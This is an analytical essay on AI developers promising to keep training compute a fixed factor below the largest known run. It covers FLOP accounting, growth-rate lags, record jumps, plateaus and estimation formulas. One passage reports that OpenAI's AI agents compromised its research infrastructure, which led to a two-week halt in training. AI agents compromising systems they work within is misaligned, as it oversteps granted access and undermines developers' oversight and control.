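# Defining restraint by distance from the largest known AI training run

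## The promise to stay below the largest training run

A promise to stay below the largest training run is an AI developer's commitment to train every model with at most a set fraction of the computation used in the largest known run. The developers are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build large language models. Some of them say they do not want to speed up the race to build stronger systems, but outsiders have trouble checking this because "not racing" can mean almost anything. A limit on the size of training runs at least gives outsiders a number to look for.

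### What training compute measures

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output is close to what the developer wants. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with decimal points. Training one of today's large models takes around 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running together at full speed would need just under twelve days. People usually compare training runs by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

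Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and developers track its progress by the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen ("perplexity" expresses the same thing on another scale). In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems, writing code and being honest among the things this second stage teaches, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Both stages use compute, so anyone adding up the compute used in training has to count both.

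The idea that a count of operations indicates how powerful a model is dates from the mid-2010s, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Some people who later worked at Anthropic had noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter, and they guessed that total training compute might be the most important ingredient. In 2019 several of them turned the guess into "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves as its size and training data grow. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), that each doubling of a model's size reduces the loss by about the same amount. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote more loosely in his essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

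If that is even approximately right, a margin makes more sense as a ratio than as an amount, because on a logarithmic scale, dividing compute by ten lowers capability by the same step whether the starting point is 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The practical effect of that step may differ, though. In the 2022 interview, Amodei gave the example of a model with five billion parameters that always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the sum right 70 or 80% of the time, although the loss had fallen smoothly between them. Compute is also only one of the three ingredients Anthropic listed, alongside data and better algorithms, so a developer with good algorithms can get further on a smaller run.

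### Staying close, but behind

A wish to do less is only part of the case for holding back. Anthropic argued in 2023 that useful safety research needs large models. Some of the problems it worried about might appear only in systems near human level, and some of its safety methods did not work on small models. Researchers also had to see how those methods changed with scale, and if large models turned out to be dangerous, only work on large models was likely to produce convincing evidence of it. But Anthropic conceded that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems far behind the most capable models of the time.

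Amodei had already described a compromise in the 2022 interview. He told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic should not try to build models "way bigger than other orgs are building", but should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. This sets both an upper and a lower limit. A promise to stay below the largest run includes only the upper limit, but the developer already has its own interest in staying above the lower one.

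By November 2026, Amodei's account had shifted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose the company because of it, and the rivals they turned down become interested in the practice. He writes that a leading company has more influence on the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and says Anthropic has handled it imperfectly for six years, sometimes giving up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. He still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he is now convinced that the field has to slow down.

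In a footnote, Amodei also allows that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a company can spread good practices from second place, the case for fighting over first is weaker, and that the fight itself induces others to race. He also finds Anthropic's idea of "the top" badly inadequate, which makes the bargain worse still.

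His argument favours second place over first, but it does not show that second place is harmless. A follower a few months behind sells to the same customers and recruits from the same pool of researchers, and a leader that slows down can expect to lose both. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) similarly suggests that laboratories might like to pause but feel competitive pressure to keep training larger models, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. A margin that only one company adopts relieves less of that pressure. The follower's limit also rises whenever the leader trains a larger model, so the leader can never pull away by scaling up.

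The promise can offer the leader assurance that this particular rival will not overtake it in size. Whether that calms anyone seems to depend on whether the leader believes the promise and whether customers would treat the follower's model as a substitute anyway. Customers quite possibly would at a margin of two and probably would not at a margin of a hundred, but at the larger margin the follower may no longer have models worth doing safety research on.

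An objection from the other side is that falling behind hands the decisive role to someone less careful. Roger Dearnaley made it in a comment under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He argued that stopping alone is a bad bet for a developer that thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it moves fast itself and about 60% if a rival does. The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends entirely on the gap between them, which reflects the developer's opinion of its own carefulness. Someone who does not share that opinion will see little harm in the developer staying well below the largest run.

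### The rule and its four blanks

Written as a formula, the promise is short:

own run ≤ M / k

A relative margin is a rule that caps the size of a developer's training runs at M/k on any given date. M is the training compute of the reference run, the run against which the developer measures its own (usually the largest one known), and k is the margin, a number greater than one. If the reference run took 10^27 FLOP and k is 10, the cap is 10^26 FLOP. The cap rises as the largest run grows, whereas a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, stays the same whatever other developers do.

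A drafter has to settle four things that the formula leaves open: what counts as training compute, which run is the reference, how large k is, and on what date to determine the value of M.

Even an honest developer may have trouble deciding which compute to count. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a developer spends 7 × 10^25 on pretraining and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, exceeds the cap, although pretraining alone does not. Distillation raises a similar question. When a developer trains a large model and uses its output to train a smaller one, the smaller model's compute looks low only if the large model's is left out. Keep the Future Human, a policy proposal that also limits training runs, includes example rules that add the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total, which seems right. The rules also exclude trial models that the developer discards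 on human judgement. This is generous, because a company could train ten models at the full size of the cap, discard nine, and report only the tenth.

This difficulty arose in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that it took a separate clarification on Twitter to establish that the figure included reinforcement learning. A reply in the same thread pointed out that, because the disclosure covered only "most" models, Anthropic's strongest ones could have taken more. Anyone judging a promise against that disclosure would have needed both points settled in advance.

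The promise needs to name the reference run or give a procedure for identifying it. The drafter has to decide whether an outside estimate will do or only a figure from the company that trained the model, and whether a run still in progress counts. The voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 are a partial precedent. They target models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took this to mean stronger than any model already released, and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, with DALL-E 2 as the reference for images. The phrase determined which models the commitments covered and did not limit what companies could train.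 But the list counts only released models and uses a separate reference for each kind of model, and a compute margin needs both choices too. Separate references matter because a limit set by the largest language model might not restrain an image generator at all.

M should also exclude the developer's own runs. Otherwise, a company that already holds the record when it makes the promise could keep training at its own record divided by k, which might still be more compute than anyone else has used.

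There is no natural value for k. A margin large enough to take pressure off the leader may be too large for the research that justified staying close. There is also a practical lower limit. If M is an estimate, outsiders could not tell whether a developer had kept to a margin as small as 1.1.

Whether a developer keeps the promise can also depend on the date when M, the compute used in the largest known run, is measured. Suppose k is 5 and M is 5 × 10^26 FLOP in January and 10^27 by June. The cap, M/k, is then 10^26 in January and 2 × 10^26 in June. A developer that starts a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in January and finishes it in June breaks the promise under the January cap but keeps it under the June cap. Measuring M at the start is stricter, and it lets the developer know whether the run is allowed before spending the money. Measuring it at the end encourages developers to gamble on what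 rivals will do in the meantime.

### Restraint so far

The statements AI developers and their critics have made specify very few of these details. Most do not mention compute, and several set the limit by capability instead.

Anthropic's best-known early act of restraint was delaying the release of a finished model. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy the model because, as Anthropic explained, the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. The wording suggests that Claude had been ahead of what the public could use, so Anthropic may have been holding back while in the lead. A limit on training runs would not have affected this decision, because the model was already trained. Anthropic also gave no measure of the gap and described the policy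 only afterward, so nobody outside could have worked out beforehand when the gap would be small enough for release.

Two weeks after that account appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This was a demand on developers, not a promise by one, but in the formula its limit sets k at 1 and fixes the reference at GPT-4. The letter defined that limit by power, meaning capability. Nine days later, in its answers to questions, the institute restated it by size, as models "larger than GPT-4". It then called the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some compute threshold. Neither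 the letter nor the answers gave a figure for the limit.

Other statements define the distance in time. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC in April 2025 that the company preferred to build models "three or six months behind" the frontier because it is cheaper to build for a specific use once others have gone first (report carried by NBC San Diego). He called the strategy playing "a very tight second". A year later, he still saw an enormous advantage in being just behind, according to *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI* (Albergotti, 2026). This is the clearest statement of a distance from the frontier by any large developer, but it has nothing to do with safety. Microsoft could abandon the strategy as soon as costs changed without breaking a promise.

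Anthropic gave safety as the reason for its steps of late 2026. The first was a delay. Amodei writes, in the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

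A six-week delay is hard for outsiders to verify because only Anthropic knows its original schedule. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Nothing public rules this out, though another commenter thought an employee would expose such a blatant pretence. A compute margin has an advantage here because it is measured against another developer's run.

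Anthropic's other step is a waiting period, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was close to speechless at how little this was. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He now put Amodei's proposed reduction at about 5 km/h, when he thought the car should be stopped.

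Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project. He estimated that the six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research carries on, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. His estimates for the 14-day wait were larger. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated a delay of 37 days for a later milestone, superintelligence. They used the same group's model, so the rough agreement is weak confirmation. Their explanation for such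 modest effects does seem solid. Researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

OpenAI has also paused, though less voluntarily. In July 2026 it found that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and reinforcement learning on its newest models stopped for two weeks while it restored a training service with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A rule that counted only pretraining would not have registered this pause.

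Proposals for restraint rarely limit compute itself, and none sets the limit as a margin below another developer's run. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows, but it gave no rate. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that auditors verify how each company uses its compute, and that the share going to capabilities research be capped, at 15% in the version whose effect the paper estimates. Because the cap is a share of the company's own compute, a very large company could comply and still train the largest model in the world. Kaplan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits in pretraining loss, each of which a laboratory would cross only after its ability to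 understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss measures capability after pretraining, and these limits do not depend on which laboratory is ahead.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all described some form of holding back, but none of their statements gives a numerical margin in compute. The closest is Amodei's 2022 remark about models "way bigger" than other organisations', which is about model size rather than compute and gives no value for k.

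## What a fixed factor means when the largest run keeps growing

A margin is easier to judge as a length of time than as a factor. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a run a tenth its size is as large as the largest run was about a year and a half ago, even though a tenth sounds like very little. The conversion needs only a growth rate, which usually comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and estimates how much compute each took to train.

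### How fast the record has grown

Here, "the record" means the training compute of the largest known run. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (November 2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. In a summary of its main findings, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year.

In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the institute estimated such a trend from the 42 language models published since 2020 that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against publication date. The slope was 4.8-fold a year, with an interval of 4.1 to 5.6, and publication date alone accounted for 91% of the variation. The line therefore describes the top five models, while a margin usually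 refers only to the largest. It also dates each run by its publication, which may come months after training ended.

The estimated growth rate depends on which models are counted, as Epoch AI found in 2024 when it tried several definitions of the frontier. Training compute for all notable language models since mid-2017 grew about 9.5-fold a year, because language models started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. For the ten largest language models at any given time, growth after mid-2020 was about fivefold a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. For the ten largest AI systems of all kinds, it was 4.2-fold a year after 2018, or 3.3-fold if the fit included two Go-playing systems that had used huge amounts of compute on simulated games. Epoch also varied the number of top models counted from one to twenty and found the growth rate fairly stable, which is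 some reassurance that the trend for the top five can approximate growth in the largest run over several years.

The same study compared the trend with individual runs. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth would have raised the record to 10^25 by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and fivefold growth would have raised it to 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, released nine months later, also fell between the two projections. Extending both projections to February 2025 gives about 2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that month, took 4.6 × 10^26 by Epoch AI's estimate, so the trend held up well for almost five years.

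The largest run may not keep growing at its current rate for much longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs, which have been lengthening by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely and expected the largest to reach a year around 2029. If runs stopped lengthening and developers did not add chips faster, growth might drop to about 3.2-fold a year.

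### From a factor to a lag

Suppose the record M grows steadily by a factor g every year. After t years it has reached

M(t) = M(0) × g^t

and the cap is M(t) / k. When the record reaches some new size, the cap is still k times smaller, and it will reach that size only after the record has grown by a further factor of k. If this takes L years, then g^L = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lag:

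L = ln k / ln g

With k = 5 and g = 5, the lag is exactly one year. Other combinations come out as follows, in months.

| Margin k | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 39.9 | 34.3 | 30.8 |

Uncertainty about the growth rate changes the lag only moderately. At k = 10, the lag is between 15 and 20 months across the whole interval, and it would be almost two years if growth slowed to 3.2-fold.

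The choice of k matters more, but the lag grows only with the logarithm of k. At g = 5, raising the margin from 10 to 100 adds another 17 months, the same as going from no margin to a margin of 10. A five-year lag would require a margin of 3,125. Against a record of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that would limit a developer to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what GPT-3 took in 2020, and few developers would promise to stay within that limit.

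The formula also works in reverse. A delay of L years corresponds to a factor of g^L. At g = 5, the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run correspond to a factor of about 1.2 (1.17 at g = 4 and 1.23 at g = 6). Microsoft's stated preference for building models three to six months behind the frontier corresponds to a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which corresponds to a factor of 2.2 to 5. These are gaps in capability or schedule, and nobody has shown that the compute gaps match them. The conversion only gives how much the record would normally grow in that time, but it still helps in choosing k. A developer with a margin of 10 would be further behind in compute than Amodei thinks Chinese models are in capability. A margin of 1.2 commits a developer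 to about as much as a six-week delay.

Another way to measure how far back a margin puts a developer is to count the models ahead of it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a historical median of three notable models a year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. A developer at k = 10 would therefore be just outside a small group. Epoch's central projection is that this group will grow to 11 models by 2030, so the same margin would leave more models ahead of the developer.

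### A limit on position

If the largest known training run grows fivefold in a year, so does the cap. On a logarithmic graph the two are parallel lines, and the fixed factor k determines only the distance between them. A relative margin therefore limits how close a developer can get to the largest run without setting a fixed limit on the absolute size of what it trains.

A cap set at a fixed fraction of the largest known training run can rise a great deal over several years. A developer that promised in May 2020 to stay a factor of ten below the largest run, then GPT-3, would have started with a cap of 3 × 10^22 FLOP. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the largest run had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cap would have risen to 5 × 10^25. The developer could then have trained a model with more than twice the compute of GPT-4 without breaking its promise.

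The same holds for any amount of compute someone might consider dangerous, such as 10^28 FLOP. Starting from a record of 5 × 10^26 and growing fivefold a year, the largest run reaches 10^28 in about 1.9 years. With a margin of 10, the cap reaches it in about 3.3 years, which is the same 17-month lag. That delay could be valuable if other people used it to find out what models of that size do, because the restrained developer would then know more when it started its own run. But anyone who believes that no company should train at 10^28 in the foreseeable future has no reason to be satisfied with a margin.

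In this respect, a margin is more like a delay than a ceiling, but a single delay is easier to undo. A developer that starts one run six weeks late can start the next on its old schedule or make it larger, and within a year the delay may have no remaining effect. A margin applies to every run, so the lag lasts as long as the promise.

### Jumps and plateaus

All of this assumes steady growth, but the size of the largest known run rises in jumps, each time a company publishes a larger one.

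The biggest recent jump came with Grok 3, which raised the record by a factor of about nine. Epoch AI's table of large models lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the previous record holder, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25. The factor is rough because Epoch AI labels its Gemini figure "low-precision". Grok 3 is about twelve times as large as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is listed at 3.8 × 10^25, below the Gemini figure. A developer that had just trained at half the old record, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would have dropped to about one-eighteenth of the record when Grok 3 appeared, without changing anything.

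One can check how well the lag formula describes a record that moves like this by taking the size of each past record and counting the months until the cap would have allowed a run of that size. The table gives these lags in months, using Epoch AI's estimates and its figure for Grok 4.

| Run | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9 | 23 | 23 |
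| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | over 19 | over 19 | over 19 |
| Formula, g = 5 | | | 5 | 12 | 17 |

In every case the actual lag was longer than the formula gives, though the 19 months for Gemini at k = 10 is borderline because Grok 4 only just reached ten times Gemini's size. Under the formula, a developer with a margin of 2 would have expected to be allowed a model of Gemini's size after five months, but would actually have had to wait fourteen. At small margins the lag depends almost entirely on when the next jump happens, so margins of 2 and 5 gave the same wait between Gemini and Grok 3.

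A jump in the largest run can also eliminate the lag. On the day of Grok 3's release, the cap at k = 2 rose from 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26, more than four times the largest run known the day before. A developer could have started a run of that size immediately and, until others followed xAI, would have had the second-largest model in the world. At k = 5 the new cap was 9.2 × 10^25, still well above the previous record, held by Gemini. At k = 10 it was slightly below that record. Whenever the largest run grows by more than a factor of k at once, the cap passes the previous record, and the promise no longer keeps a developer behind the rest of the field, only behind the company that set the new record.

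The size of the largest known training run has plateaued since Grok 3. Grok 4 used only slightly more compute, and Epoch AI's summary still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. That summary may be out of date, since the largest data centre it lists has less than half the capacity of the one on the November dashboard, but there is no sign of a later record with a published figure. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, going by Kaplan's disclosure. Grok 5, the obvious candidate for a new record, had still not been released on 7 December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Another company may have trained a larger model without saying so, in which case the plateau is partly due to missing public information.

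A shortage of chips does not explain it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, a total of about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly the compute used to train Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that the companies put their compute into experiments with better training methods instead. It notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

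When the largest run stops growing, the cap stops rising too. For a developer with a margin of 10, it has been 5 × 10^25 FLOP since July 2025. The table of lags suggested that this developer would by now be able to use almost ten times as much compute, so the promise has become much stricter than the table implied. Meanwhile, its rivals can increase their compute up to the record and improve their methods, while the developer can only improve its methods. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the promise. If the purpose is never to push others towards larger runs, the cap should stay still while nobody else scales up. If the purpose is to stay a known distance behind while remaining useful for safety research, a long plateau can put the developer at a much greater disadvantage than it intended.

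In late 2026, it would have been a serious mistake to avoid the unevenness by measuring from the trend instead of the record. Extending the two lines from GPT-3 to December 2026 gives 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP at fourfold growth a year and 1.1 × 10^28 at fivefold. The largest known run is one fifth of the lower figure. A limit set a factor of 10 below the higher figure would permit a run of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of the largest known run, so a developer could set a new record while claiming to hold back. The fitted trend is still fivefold because a line fitted to more than six years of data responds slowly to one flat year.

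The plateau could also end abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The largest data centre on the November dashboard, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Using all of it at the same efficiency, its owner could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week, and a three-month run would be about thirteen times as large. That would raise the cap at k = 10 from 5 × 10^25 to roughly 6.6 × 10^26, above the present record. The real figure would probably be lower, because Colossus 2 was training seven models at once in April and also supplies computing power to Anthropic, according to 凤凰网. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's delayed run would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the current record. Before Anthropic's disclosure, his guess was four times higher, but he was then counting lower-precision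 operations, so the two numbers are not quite comparable.

### Which day's record counts

A cap can easily change enough during one run for the run to break the January cap and keep the June one, as in the earlier example. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to Lee. At g = 5, the record grows by a factor of about 1.5 in that time. During a year-long run it would grow fivefold, so a developer with a margin of 5 that measured at the end could start a run as large as the record was on the day training began.

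Release comes later still, since companies test a model before they sell it. Suppose a developer trains for three months and tests for another three. If it reads M on the first day and uses a margin of 5, the record will on average have grown by a factor of 2.2 by the day of release, and the model will be about eleven times below it. If the developer reads M on the day of release, the model will be only five times below. So on a steady trend, a margin of 5 at release is about as strict as a margin of 2.2 at the start. Two promises with the same k can differ by half a year of growth, so anyone comparing their factors first has to check which date each promise uses for M.

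A model enters the public record only when its developer reveals it, so Epoch AI warns that its data trail actual training. Epoch AI says it then generally takes up to two weeks to add a major model to its database. If the company with the largest run keeps it private for six months, a developer that measures from the published record is 2.2 times further behind the actual largest run than its promise requires. This makes the promise stricter, which an outsider may not mind, but the developer should know about it when choosing k. The effect can be larger, since almost a year passed between the training and deployment of Anthropic's first Claude.

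Reading M at the end of training or at release has a worse problem, because it tempts developers to gamble on a rival's next model. Grok 5 shows how badly that gamble can go. Musk announced in November 2025 that it would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and it was due in the first quarter of 2026. 凤凰网 reports that by April he was also talking about a ten-trillion-parameter model, without saying which of the two would be Grok 5. In November 2026 he thought Grok 5 might take another two or three months.

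A developer with a margin of 10 that heard the first announcement might have expected the record to reach 10^27 by spring, raising its own cap to 10^26, since doubling the parameters roughly doubles the compute if the amount of training data stays the same. Suppose it started a 10^26 run, planning to release the model in the summer, and Grok 5 had still not come out by then. The developer would have a finished model at a fifth of the record, having promised a tenth. It would have to either break its promise or shelve an expensive model, and every commercial consideration would favour breaking the promise.

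If the developer reads M when training starts, from figures already public that day, this cannot happen, and a later jump in M only gives the developer more room for its next run. But the start of a run may not be a clear event. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both practise continued pretraining, which means further training a model the company has already trained. A developer could then start small and keep extending the same model for a year. A rule would close most of this gap if it treated each extension as a new start and compared the total compute spent on the model so far with that day's cap. The developer would still have to say when each extension began, because outsiders cannot see that.

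### When several developers adopt the margin

So far the record has come from companies that have not adopted a margin. If every developer adopts a margin above 1, they must all stay below the existing record, so nobody can set a new one. M stays at its value on the day the last developer joined, and the cap stays at M/k. If this had happened in late 2026 with a margin of 10, no company could have trained above 5 × 10^25 FLOP again. The relative limit becomes a fixed threshold, set by whichever run happened to be the largest at the time rather than by a judgment about what level is safe.

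The cap could even fall if the promise refers to the largest run of the past two years, or to models still in use, because the old record eventually stops counting. Once all the runs from before the agreement have dropped out, the largest remaining run is at most M/k, and the new cap is M/k². With a record of 5 × 10^26 and a margin of 10, the new cap is 5 × 10^24, about a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4. The cap would fall by another factor of ten each time the older runs dropped out. Some people would welcome this, but a developer is unlikely to have intended it. A promise that refers to the largest known run of all time avoids it.

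A single developer outside the agreement can end the freeze. Suppose all the American developers adopt the margin and a Chinese developer does not. If its compute is behind theirs by the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives for capability, the record stays the same for 6 to 12 months while it catches up. After that, each new record it sets raises everyone else's cap in proportion, and growth continues at the outsider's pace. The members of the agreement are then limited to 1/k of the compute in the outsider's largest run. At k = 10 this puts them 17 months behind, and most of them would probably leave the agreement rather than accept that.

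Lifland makes a similar point about slowing down within the United States in general. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and that the American lead over China is far too short to provide them, so some international agreement is probably necessary. A compute margin cannot solve this problem, and may bring it on sooner than an agreement without a reference run would, because the members have tied their limits to the outsider's behaviour. Under the common limits on pretraining loss that Kaplan discusses, a larger run by an outside company would not change the rules, although the pressure to abandon them would be just as strong.

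An outsider that wastes an enormous amount of compute on poor methods raises the cap for everybody as much as one that uses it well. Grok 4 came close to being such a case, if it was no better than models trained with less compute. The rule could also be abused, since a developer that wants a higher cap gains from any large run elsewhere and might sell or lend a rival the computing power for it.

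The worst results come from a rule that lets developers go slightly past the record. Read literally, Amodei's 2022 remark about models "way bigger" than other organisations' would permit this, because a model 1.5 times the size of the biggest rival's is arguably not way bigger. Suppose two developers follow this rule and take turns. The first trains at 1.5 times the record, which becomes the new record, and the second then trains at 1.5 times that. After five turns the record has grown by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6, even though both developers followed the rule at every step.

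How fast the record grows depends on how long each turn takes. If runs take about three months, as for GPT-4, there are four turns a year and the record grows 5.1-fold (1.5^4), which is the yearly growth rate of the past six years, when no such rule existed. With six-month turns the record would grow only 2.25-fold a year, but the slower pace would be due to the length of the turns, which developers could shorten whenever they had enough chips.

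Data centres have already followed this pattern without any promise. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, and that facilities used by several companies have held it in turn. In June 2025, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic took the record from Musk's Colossus 1. It had the capacity of 300,000 H100 chips, 1.5 times Colossus 1's 200,000. Steps of that size would double the record every seven months if one came roughly every four months.

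A margin barely above 1 would not reliably prevent this. If k is 1.1 and a developer overestimates its rival's run by 50%, it will train a larger model than the rival did while believing it has kept its promise. The rival may then do the same, and the largest run will grow almost as it would under a rule that allowed overtaking.

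## Establishing the size of the largest run

The cap M/k can only be as accurate as M, and the companies with the largest runs rarely publish their size. xAI has never disclosed how many operations it used to train Grok 3 or Grok 4. The usual figures, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, are Epoch AI's estimates, based on remarks about the number of chips, the months of training and how many times more compute the models used than earlier ones. Anyone who uses these estimates to judge whether a promise was kept needs to know their margin of error.

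### Four ways to estimate a run

If outsiders know which chips a developer used and for how long, they can work out how many operations the chips performed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain to companies when the EU's AI Act applies to them, give the formula

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach, which is below 100% because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, puts utilisation in large runs at around 30 to 50%. One of its worked examples is ImageGPT, a 2020 model that OpenAI said took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia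 V100 chip. With a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training compute is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

For recent models, even the number of chips may be a guess. Epoch AI estimated the number for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at between 40,000 and 100,000, using satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third party's estimate. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it gave the figures as electrical power, which outsiders have to convert into chips. Even an exact figure for capacity would give only an upper limit on the size of a run, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments.

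A different method needs no information about hardware. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, training performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterward, so

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The European Commission applies this to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the inputs, because it avoids guessing the utilisation. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P has to be the number in use. The leading companies now usually keep both P and D secret.

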